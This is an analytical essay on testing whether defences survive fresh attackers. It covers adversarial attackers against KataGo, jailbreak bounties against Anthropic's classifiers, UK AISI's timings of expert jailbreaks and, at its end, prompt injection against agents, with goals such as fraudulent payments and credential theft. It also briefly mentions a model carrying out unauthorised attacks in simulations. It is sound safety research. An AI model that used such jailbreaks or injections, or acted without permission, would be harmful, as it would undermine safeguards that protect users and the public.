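Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

The first was KataGo's own retraining, to which Wu had added positions that online players had found. By December 2023 this retraining had run for a year, and the resulting version never lost to the original attacker. The researchers trained two attackers, Continuous and Gift, that beat it. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers' games. Continuous's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and Gift's fell from 91% to zero at 512. The researchers trained a third attacker, Big, against the May 2024 version.

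For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The ninth version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, including the original one. It was slightly weaker than the 2022 KataGo in ordinary play, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. The researchers tested it against the ninth round's attacker, which no version had trained against, and two attackers from outside the sequence, Atari and Stall.

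The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this could explain why the program misjudges large rings. The researchers trained the new program only on its own games, with no positions from the attacks. It reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, despite never having practised against it.

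The table lists the new attackers. Each one used 600 visits for each of its own moves. The total cost includes the earlier attacker from which training started, and the added cost excludes it.

| Program (GPU-days to train) | New attacker | Started from | Win rate at the program's visits per move | Total GPU-days | Added GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (33,482) | Continuous | Updated cyclic attacker | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 1,098 |
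| KataGo, December 2023 (33,482) | Gift | Early copy of the original | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 1,697 |
| KataGo, May 2024 (41,511) | Big | Updated cyclic attacker | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 293 |
| After nine rounds (28,296) | Ninth-round | Eighth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds (28,296) | Atari | Early copy of the original | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 1,237 |
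| After nine rounds (28,296) | Stall | Original cyclic attacker | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 2,434 | 211 |
| Vision transformer (563) | Transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 | 409 |

Every defence failed, but how badly depended on the search setting. Someone who tested the ninth-round KataGo only with Atari and Stall would call it broken at 512 visits and nearly safe at 4,096. Even without any search of their own, Atari, Stall and Gift won 13% to 29% of games against programs using 512 visits, so they were not winning simply by searching more than their opponents.

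An attacker trained on a different program won only 2.5% of games against the transformer, but after further training it won 78%, with the transformer using 128 times as much search. A low win rate for an attacker trained on another program can therefore be misleading. The further-trained attacker also beat a small convolutional program that the researchers had trained for comparison, so the weakness doesn't seem to depend on either design.

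### How independent the new attackers were

All seven attackers are held-out attackers, since the patches they faced used none of their games, but none was trained from scratch. Five were trained starting from the finished cyclic attacker, which had already learned to exploit the weakness that the retraining was meant to fix. Their wins show that this weakness survived, but they are poor evidence of whether KataGo has others.

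Atari and Gift started from a copy of the original attacker saved after 164 GPU-days, when it could first beat KataGo without search. Tseng and colleagues classify this copy as non-cyclic and compare Atari to an attacker trained from scratch. I'd be more cautious about that comparison, because the copy had already learned some ways of playing.

Wang and colleagues had examined games from about the same stage of training. They found that the attacker left many single stones open to capture, and that the large group it captured was sometimes already a ring. Atari continued to leave single stones open to capture, which gave it its name (a stone is in *atari* when the opponent can capture it on the next move), and ended up with a cyclic attack.

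Across the two studies, only the first cyclic attacker started from scratch against a patched program, and it found a weakness unrelated to the patched one. The passing rule had completely blocked the old method, so the attacker needed a different one to succeed. Two attackers, Gift and Atari, started from the early copy, and only Gift found a different weakness. All five that started from a finished cyclic attacker kept using cyclic attacks. These are few cases, but they suggest that attackers that share less with the old ones are more likely to find something new.

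Tseng and colleagues also tested attackers against programs they had not trained against. At 4,096 visits, the ninth-round attacker won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo. The original attacker won none, and Continuous, which had trained against that program, won 65%. Continuous did steadily worse against each of the first four versions from the repeated rounds, then levelled off, and won only 5% of games against the ninth. A developer testing only with Continuous would have concluded that four rounds nearly solved the problem, although the ninth-round attacker could still win 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

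### Variants of one weakness, or many weaknesses

Six of the seven attackers used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defences are simple. A person can stop the ninth-round attacker, the transformer's attacker and Big by capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring. They can stop Atari by not filling in the ring's own last free point, for example by capturing one of the exposed stones instead. KataGo's network didn't generalize across these differences, and a version that had learned to handle one kind of ring could still lose to another.

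A KataGo developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the board*, an online summary of the study. Fights around a ring can differ in a huge number of ways, such as how much space the ring encloses, how secure the inner group is and how many moves each side needs to capture the other. Ordinary practice games rarely contain rings, so the network has little data to learn from and many separate flaws remain. An attacker in training finds one or two of them more or less arbitrarily, and once it is winning, training does little to push it towards the rest.

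In terms of the earlier two-region example, what people describe as one region is many regions for the network. Whether the new attacks exploited "the same weakness" therefore depends on whether one uses people's categories or the network's. The network's categories matter more for predicting whether a patch will hold.

Gift's attack is different under either description. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, the rule then prevents it from recapturing, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. According to the developer's comment, changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions, probably because the rule almost never matters in normal games.

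The weakness that Gift exploits predates KataGo's later training, since the developer found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position. Yet Gift won no games against the 2022 KataGo, even when that version used only 4 visits. So an attacker can fail completely against a version that has the weakness it was trained to exploit.

### What computing power measures

Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games, using no more computing power per move than its opponent. If $C(a)$ is the cost of training attacker $a$, and $s$ is the required win rate, the robustness of a program is

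$$R_s=\min\{C(a): a \text{ wins at least a share } s \text{ of games}\}.$$

No experiment can measure this minimum, because an attacker that takes less effort might always exist. Each successful attacker sets only an upper limit on it. Comparing the effort needed to attack two versions therefore compares two upper limits, which may differ because of luck in training.

The attackers Big and Continuous were trained from the same starting attacker. Continuous needed another 1,098 GPU-days of training to beat the December 2023 KataGo. Big needed 293 to beat the May 2024 version, which had been through more retraining, and Big had a higher win rate. Tseng and colleagues think this is probably because Continuous had a slow training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve, rather than because the extra retraining made KataGo easier to attack.

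Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions they trained on, but the ninth-round attacker beat those same versions. A project that stopped after round eight could have reported success. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. To treat a failed attack as evidence of safety, a developer would need several long runs from different starting points.

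Finding new attacks took much more computing power than fixing known ones. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent on retraining in all nine rounds. The ninth-round attacker took 26% as much computing power as its target, but that comparison includes KataGo's original training, which accounts for most of the target's 28,296 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to train varied attackers might eventually make it possible to cover enough of them.

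### Limits of the experiments

The attackers had more access than many real attackers would have. They could run the target's network on any position and play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed. An attacker facing an online service that limits queries, or that learns from its losses, would have a harder time.

Once someone has found an attack, though, others may be able to use it without that access. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attackers' games and then tried their methods without a computer's help. He beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with Big's method. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with Continuous's method, even at only 512 visits, and he couldn't get Gift's to work at 256 visits or more.

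A win rate also doesn't show how many weaknesses a program has. An attacker that wins 97% of its games may be exploiting one flaw or a hundred, and it needs only one. If a patch removed half of KataGo's flaws in handling rings, a newly trained attacker could exploit one of the others and win just as often. The only effect of the patch might be that finding a working attack takes longer, and training runs differ enough to hide that.

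### Work since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, its estimated probability of losing to a cyclic attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. Neither network had trained on the attack, so this was a fairer test than replaying attacks used in a patch. But Ju and colleagues left new attack strategies to future work, and the pure transformer had also looked safe against the original attacker.

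More recent reports don't settle whether the weakness remains. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he used ordinary play. A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs with deliberately weak, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The news report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), includes no game records and doesn't identify a current version of KataGo that lost this way.

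## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: an invited red team, then the public

From 2024 on, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack successive versions of a filter against jailbreaks, first by invitation and then in a public challenge. Most of them probably had no part in building the filter, so they were closer to a fresh red team than Redwood's contractors were. But Anthropic changed both the filter and the rules between tests. The tests are also complicated because, unlike in Go, a person or program has to judge what counts as a success. When someone tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the judgment depends on how much detail is required, and a different standard can change the count from zero successes to nine.

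### What the classifiers do

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system in which two additional language models guard Claude. The input classifier reads the user's request and can block it. After each token of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

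The researchers started from a list of allowed and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers then used programs to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on the results and a pool of harmless requests.

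### The invited program

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, professional bug hunters and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

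Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for one method that would get Claude to answer them all. A program scored each answer for relevant detail, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those from a model without safeguards. Participants learned which answers had passed and could usually resubmit once. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours and filed 113 reports, none of which contained passing answers to all ten questions.

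One report did seem to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they didn't count it. Leaving it out makes sense in a test of the classifier, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

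### The revised version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused far less. They used a smaller model, added many more examples of allowed content and reset the thresholds. The new version's main purpose was to reduce false alarms, so it was not a patch, but it could have let attacks back in.

Anthropic first tested the new version of its classifiers only with automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that 4.4% of generated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The researchers set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the training examples, so the test did more than repeat known attacks. However, they also chose the classifiers' thresholds using their own collection of attacks, and no attacker was adapting to the new version.

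The revised version refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude without classifiers, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. The difference was not statistically significant. The figure isn't directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the revised version covered only chemical weapons. With a list covering the prototype's wider range of weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a large improvement.

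From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system, apparently in this revised version. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether a participant could move on. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, a second borderline and the other two not universal.

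### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that was more like a patch. After further testing revealed two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design, the researchers redesigned the system to catch them. The new classifier evaluates each answer together with the request. In the final version, a check that takes little compute screens all traffic using Claude's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

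The researchers paid red-teamers to attack four versions, and called an attack a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
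| Joint classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues also tested their classifiers on held-out attackers, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. With the activation check alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But these attackers had never practised against this new check, and such practice made a great difference in the Go experiments.

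The three main tests with human attackers compare as follows.

| | Invited program | Public challenge | Final successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 | not published |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | about 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Needed for full success | 10 of 10 answers | 8 of 8 answers, by one method | 8 of 8 answers |
| Full successes | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline | 0 |
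| Lesser successes | 9 reports with more than 6 answers | 2 entrants with all 8 answers, not by one method | 1 attack with more than 5 answers |
| Refusals | 44% of traffic | 0.38 points added | 0.05% of traffic |

(The chart in Anthropic's post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried. The refusal figure for the challenge is the one published for the revised version.)

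### How the criterion changes the count

In 4,720 hours, 183 people working for at most $15,000 found no universal jailbreak, but only a full set of ten answers counted as one. If seven answers had been enough, there would have been nine successes. The best report would have had five acceptable answers if each had needed as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

Requiring an answer to every question also makes the result depend on the hardest one. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest of the ten questions, compared with over 30 for the easiest. But together the participants got passing answers to all ten, so someone who collected their methods could have done the same without a universal jailbreak.

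On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticized the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that making such a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate of the best participant. An attacker who needs detailed answers at all $N$ steps then has a $0.6^N$ chance of getting them, or 0.6% for ten steps. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't try again with another method or fill the gaps from a textbook. So the strict criterion is suited to assessing the risk from an amateur who depends on the model for everything, but not from a chemist who is stuck on two steps.

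The grading could also overstate how serious partial successes were. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long and full of related technical detail but much less useful than answers from an unguarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues also use "universal" inconsistently. They define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, but when they report that nobody found one, they mean one that works on all eight. By their stated definition, the one high-risk vulnerability in the final version was universal, and so were all 13 in the previous design.

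The size and structure of the prize also affect what participants submit. In the invited program, they received the full payment for a question even if their answer had only half the detail, so they had little reason to improve it. For the last two versions, Anthropic paid extra for more detailed answers and shifted money from partial successes to universal ones. Even so, someone who could sell a jailbreak for more than $35,000 might not report it.

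### Which comparisons hold up

The public challenge showed that the revised version had a universal jailbreak, but not that the revision had weakened the filter. The prototype withstood 4,720 hours of testing and the revised version failed within 3,700, but one success compared with none could easily be chance. The tests also differed in other ways. The challenge was open to everyone and lasted a week instead of two months. It covered only chemical weapons, and participants could use the automated grader repeatedly, which Anthropic says made attacks easier than they would be in real life. The successes came after Anthropic announced the prizes, so it's unclear whether the money, the practice or the extra days made the difference.

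The tests of the successor seem more comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues count vulnerabilities per attempt. The rate fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000, or by almost three quarters. Suppose the two versions were in fact equally hard to break. The final version received a share $s=198/893\approx0.22$ of the combined attempts, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22% chance of turning up there. The chance that no more than one did is

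$$(1-s)^{14}+14s(1-s)^{13}\approx 0.15.$$

The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence, because if the versions were equally robust, there would still be a 37% chance that all four successes on the full set of questions were against the previous design.

Across the three newer versions combined, participants found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that judging requests and answers together helps. But one person may have found several of the vulnerabilities, which would make the evidence weaker than the 4% figure implies.

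Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It gave red-teamers free access instead of credits, showed them sample questions with the grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. Free access may encourage careless attempts, which would lower the success rate per attempt, while seeing the grading criteria probably raises it. The only comparisons under the same rules are between the first two versions and between the last two. The newer version did better in both, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time for the first pair and half the time for the second. Anthropic could have made a fair comparison across the rule change by randomly assigning some participants to the previous design under the new rules.

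Refusals are easier to measure, but the size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the successor, claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third if the baseline is the previous design's refusal rate in actual use, which was 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

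### What an estimated hour measures

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours participants spent from their queries because the participants, unlike Redwood's contractors, did not log their time. They divided time into equal intervals and counted each interval in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the researchers warn that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

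For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues counted time in fixed five-minute intervals. Someone who sends a query every 15 minutes for an hour would get credit for 20 minutes under this method, but for the full hour with 15-minute intervals. The totals of 4,720 and 1,736 may therefore be in different units.

Adding up everyone's hours also treats every hour as equally useful. People who repeat well-known prompts, or who use the free access for their own purposes, inflate the total without testing much. Cunningham and colleagues tried to exclude the second group from their count of attempts by dropping users whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked. Hints can make the recorded time understate the effort behind an attack, because someone who starts from another person's hint may need only two hours to finish what took a group weeks to develop. It is hard to stop people from trading hints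 in a public challenge.

The number of hours each person works also matters. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in the invited program and about 11 in the public challenge. Suppose an attack takes any competent person 40 hours of continuous learning. Then 339 people working 11 hours each would all fail, while 92 people working 40 hours each would all succeed, in about the same total time. A figure of 40 hours is plausible, because red-teamers reported an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got the previous design to answer all eight questions, and 100 hours for the one that did so on the joint classifier. Timing individual experts from start to finish, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later did, avoids some of these problems.

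### Tests of the deployed versions

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, initially only against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that its bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that the company had found remedies for them. One way it patches the classifiers is to generate many imitations of an attack it has found and train on them. According to the report, this substantially reduces how often similar attacks succeed, but helps less against different ones.

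Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that the bounty began with participants from the 2024 program and then took new applicants, with a top prize of $25,000. Anthropic hasn't published separate results for the two groups, so we can't tell whether the newcomers found different errors.

Other testers had more success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers, both before and after deployment. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on that version without finding one. This contrast is probably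 the clearest result in the series, because only the attackers and their resources differed. UK AISI has since announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

By 2026, the distinction between universal and partial jailbreaks also mattered outside research. In June, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. The company described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". When Anthropic later redeployed another model, Claude Fable 5, it published a draft framework for rating jailbreak severity, which could replace a yes-or-no criterion with a scale.

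Outsiders can't easily check such claims. The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000, forbid participants to publish the test questions or to disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy about working attacks on weapons safeguards is sensible, but Anthropic could publish how many people took part, how long each one worked and how many questions each attack got the model to answer.

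## The UK AI Security Institute's timings of expert attackers

The hours spent on Anthropic's bounties came from hundreds of people of very different ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, instead times its own experts as they try to get past the safeguards of new models. The experts then tell the developers what they found. They test models from most of the leading companies, so their times can show differences between developers, which a single company's bounty can't.

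The institute measures how much expert time it takes to build a strong universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must reliably produce answers to forbidden requests that are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard seems higher than that of Anthropic's invited program, which paid in full for answers with half the detail. The result is a *time to first failure*, the effort attackers spend before their first success against a given version. Redwood's 13 and 26 minutes were averages over many failures, whereas the institute times only the first.

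### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first system, and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The two attacks performed similarly, so a difference in their quality doesn't explain the gap. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

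AISI cautions that the success of these attacks may not indicate risk, because a model can comply with a request and still give answers that are wrong or that a novice couldn't use. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

The UK government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute names neither the systems nor their developers, so the two may not be versions of one product. They may differ in many ways, including the underlying model and the filters around it. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the effect of a patch, even if patches contributed to it.

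### A public weakness and a new one

The expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the results, that his team at the institute already knew the attack. The second system required a new attack. The seven hours for the second system therefore include the time spent finding the attack, while the ten minutes for the first exclude the time somebody else had spent finding it.

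A patch can raise the measured time without making new jailbreaks any harder to develop. Suppose a system has one public jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to apply, and an expert would need six hours to develop a new one. If the developer blocks only the public jailbreak, the measured time rises 36-fold, from 10 minutes to six hours, although the patch has fixed none of the other errors.

Blocking public attacks is still worth doing, since most people who want to misuse a model can't develop their own. The real improvement probably went further than in this example. AISI reports that the progress followed new safety training, extra monitoring of conversations and more effort by developers to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But AISI would have had to time the development of a new jailbreak on both systems to learn how much harder it had become to find a new error.

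Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores separately some of the factors that the institute's timings combine. One of its four axes is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score. Another is how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The other two are how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools and how many tasks it works on. A jailbreak that took seven hours to discover could take the next person ten minutes to apply if somebody published it, so the difficulty of discovery protects the system only as long as the method stays secret or until the developer blocks it.

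Luck also affects a time to first failure. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, then for two equally robust systems the chance that one search takes at least $r$ times as long as the other is

$$\frac{2}{1+r}.$$

The formula gives 67% for a twofold difference, 18% for a tenfold difference and 5% for a 40-fold one. It fits the headline comparison poorly, because nobody had to search for the first attack. But it shows that single times such as five and seven hours are almost no evidence that one system is harder to break. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that the team was working on better ones.

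### Differences between developers, requests and kinds of access

The institute also found large differences between systems of about the same age, and even within a single system. Davies gave approximate times for two such comparisons, shown here with the headline result.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
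| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The last row allows another reading of the headline. If the two systems in the first row came from different developers, a factor of ten could be due to the difference between companies, and six months of progress would explain only a factor of about four.

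The middle row shows how much the choice of requests matters. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories, and some companies run monitoring models solely for it. AISI says a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without hurting legitimate users. Protection also had gaps within a category, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

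The time for biological misuse is like a measurement taken only in the patched region of the two-region example. It's the right measurement for someone worried about biological weapons, since a jailbreak that works only on other requests doesn't help anyone make such a weapon. But it doesn't support a claim about the system's safeguards in general, and a developer who wants to make that claim should publish a separate time for each category.

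Attackers also have an easier time when a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone who downloads them can cheaply train away the refusals and run the model without monitors. The published summary of Davies's talk describes such open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer also can't patch copies that other people already hold.

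The institute also checked whether errors disappear on their own as models become more capable and better at recognizing a harmful request. It used data from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks selected from the competition succeeded against them. The $R^2$ was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the difference was far smaller than 40 times.

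This result uses success rates instead of expert time, and GPQA is a narrow measure of capability. If the organizers chose attacks because they had succeeded against particular models, that selection could also have hidden a somewhat stronger relationship. Still, the result is consistent with the timings, in which recent models from different developers differed tenfold. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the monitor guarding it hasn't improved to match.

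### Testers who come back

The institute's experts report their jailbreaks to the developer, help fix them, and often return for the next model. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with private red-teaming companies. In its GPT-5.6 system card, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI explains that returning testers learn its policies and safeguards and don't have to start from scratch with each model.

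This clearly helps with finding errors, but it biases measurements of progress in two opposite directions, as it did with the hate-speech annotators. The experts' growing skill makes the improvement look smaller, while patches based on the attacks they reported make it look larger if the experts keep trying similar attacks.

Let $g$ be the factor by which the new model is harder than the old one for a newcomer. Let $h$ be the extra factor for returning experts because the developer has patched their kind of attack, and $s$ the factor by which they have become faster. The ratio of their two times is then

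$$R=\frac{g\,h}{s}.$$

Suppose a newcomer would need twice as long on the new model, and the patches triple returning experts' time on top of that. If the experts have also become twice as fast, their time triples, which overstates the newcomer's doubling. If they have become four times as fast, their time rises by only half, which understates it. The measured times alone can't distinguish these cases.

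Davies emphasizes that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue. Their growing skill is a reason to think that the institute's times understate the improvement, but he gave no estimate of how much the patches target his team's habits. The formula also assumes that the testers' access stays the same. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Real attackers have none of this access, so they would presumably take longer.

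A fresh red team could estimate $g$ by attacking both models in random order, as Redwood's contractors did. Even if newcomers took 21 hours per search, three times as long as the institute's expert needed for the second system, twenty searches would take 420 hours. Participants in Anthropic's invited program spent thousands of hours. It would be harder to find people with the right skills who had not already worked on the earlier model.

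### Later timings

AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026. The most useful later figures come from OpenAI's system cards.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the institute had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. An expert spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks with many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked, even against its own jailbreak, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

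Over several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Before the July launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

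These rounds are better evidence about patches than the 40-fold figure, since the same testers attacked the same model before and after each change. They show that several patches in a row left errors that experts with unusual access could find quickly. But OpenAI published no separate time for each round. "Within hours" could describe both one hour in the first round and eight in the last, in which case the patches would have helped a good deal.

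There is less evidence for the next flagship model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no test by the institute in its account of jailbreak testing. The institute did study Astra, but the work it announced in September covered attacks that the model itself carried out without permission in simulations. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock blocked behavior without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

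That sounds much better than the result for GPT-5.6, where four private companies had reported problems for OpenAI to fix. OpenAI also describes Astra as far more robust. But the companies it hired had tested its earlier models, so either a large $g$ or a large $h$ could explain why they found nothing. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and the internal policies, found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The companies may have missed these jailbreaks or started testing after OpenAI had dealt with them.

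Less is known about the institute's work on Anthropic's recent models. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, a news summary from Improve the News, mentions over 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. It also says the institute made "jailbreak progress" in its first period of testing, which could mean anything from a promising start to a nearly complete attack. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Developers take part voluntarily, so the timings cover only the models they choose to submit.

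The rapid growth in attack times doesn't seem to have continued, at least in these figures. Another 40-fold increase from seven hours would have been about 280 hours. The second system in the headline pair came out no later than October 2025, so one might have expected a time that long by April 2026, when attackers took six hours with GPT-5.5. But the six hours are for hacking and the seven for biological misuse. Safeguards against hacking are probably harder to build, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. OpenAI's accounts of the institute's tests on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 include no new time for biological misuse, so times there may have kept growing.

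Six hours might be an improvement for hacking. Davies gave the example of a model that took five hours to break on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. If those included hacking, developers may since have extended their stronger defences to a second category. A plot of only the longest time for each model would look flat despite that progress.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does most of the searching, an expert's short time may show only that the expert had a good program.

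## OpenAI's trained attacker, and testing with attackers it did not use

An AI agent that answers email or books travel has to read material that strangers wrote. Someone can hide instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. An injection is *indirect* if the instructions are in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for its user, and *direct* if the user tries to override the instructions of the company that set up the system. The Hacker News (2026) lists some of the attacker goals that OpenAI has tested, such as making fraudulent payments and uploading stored credentials.

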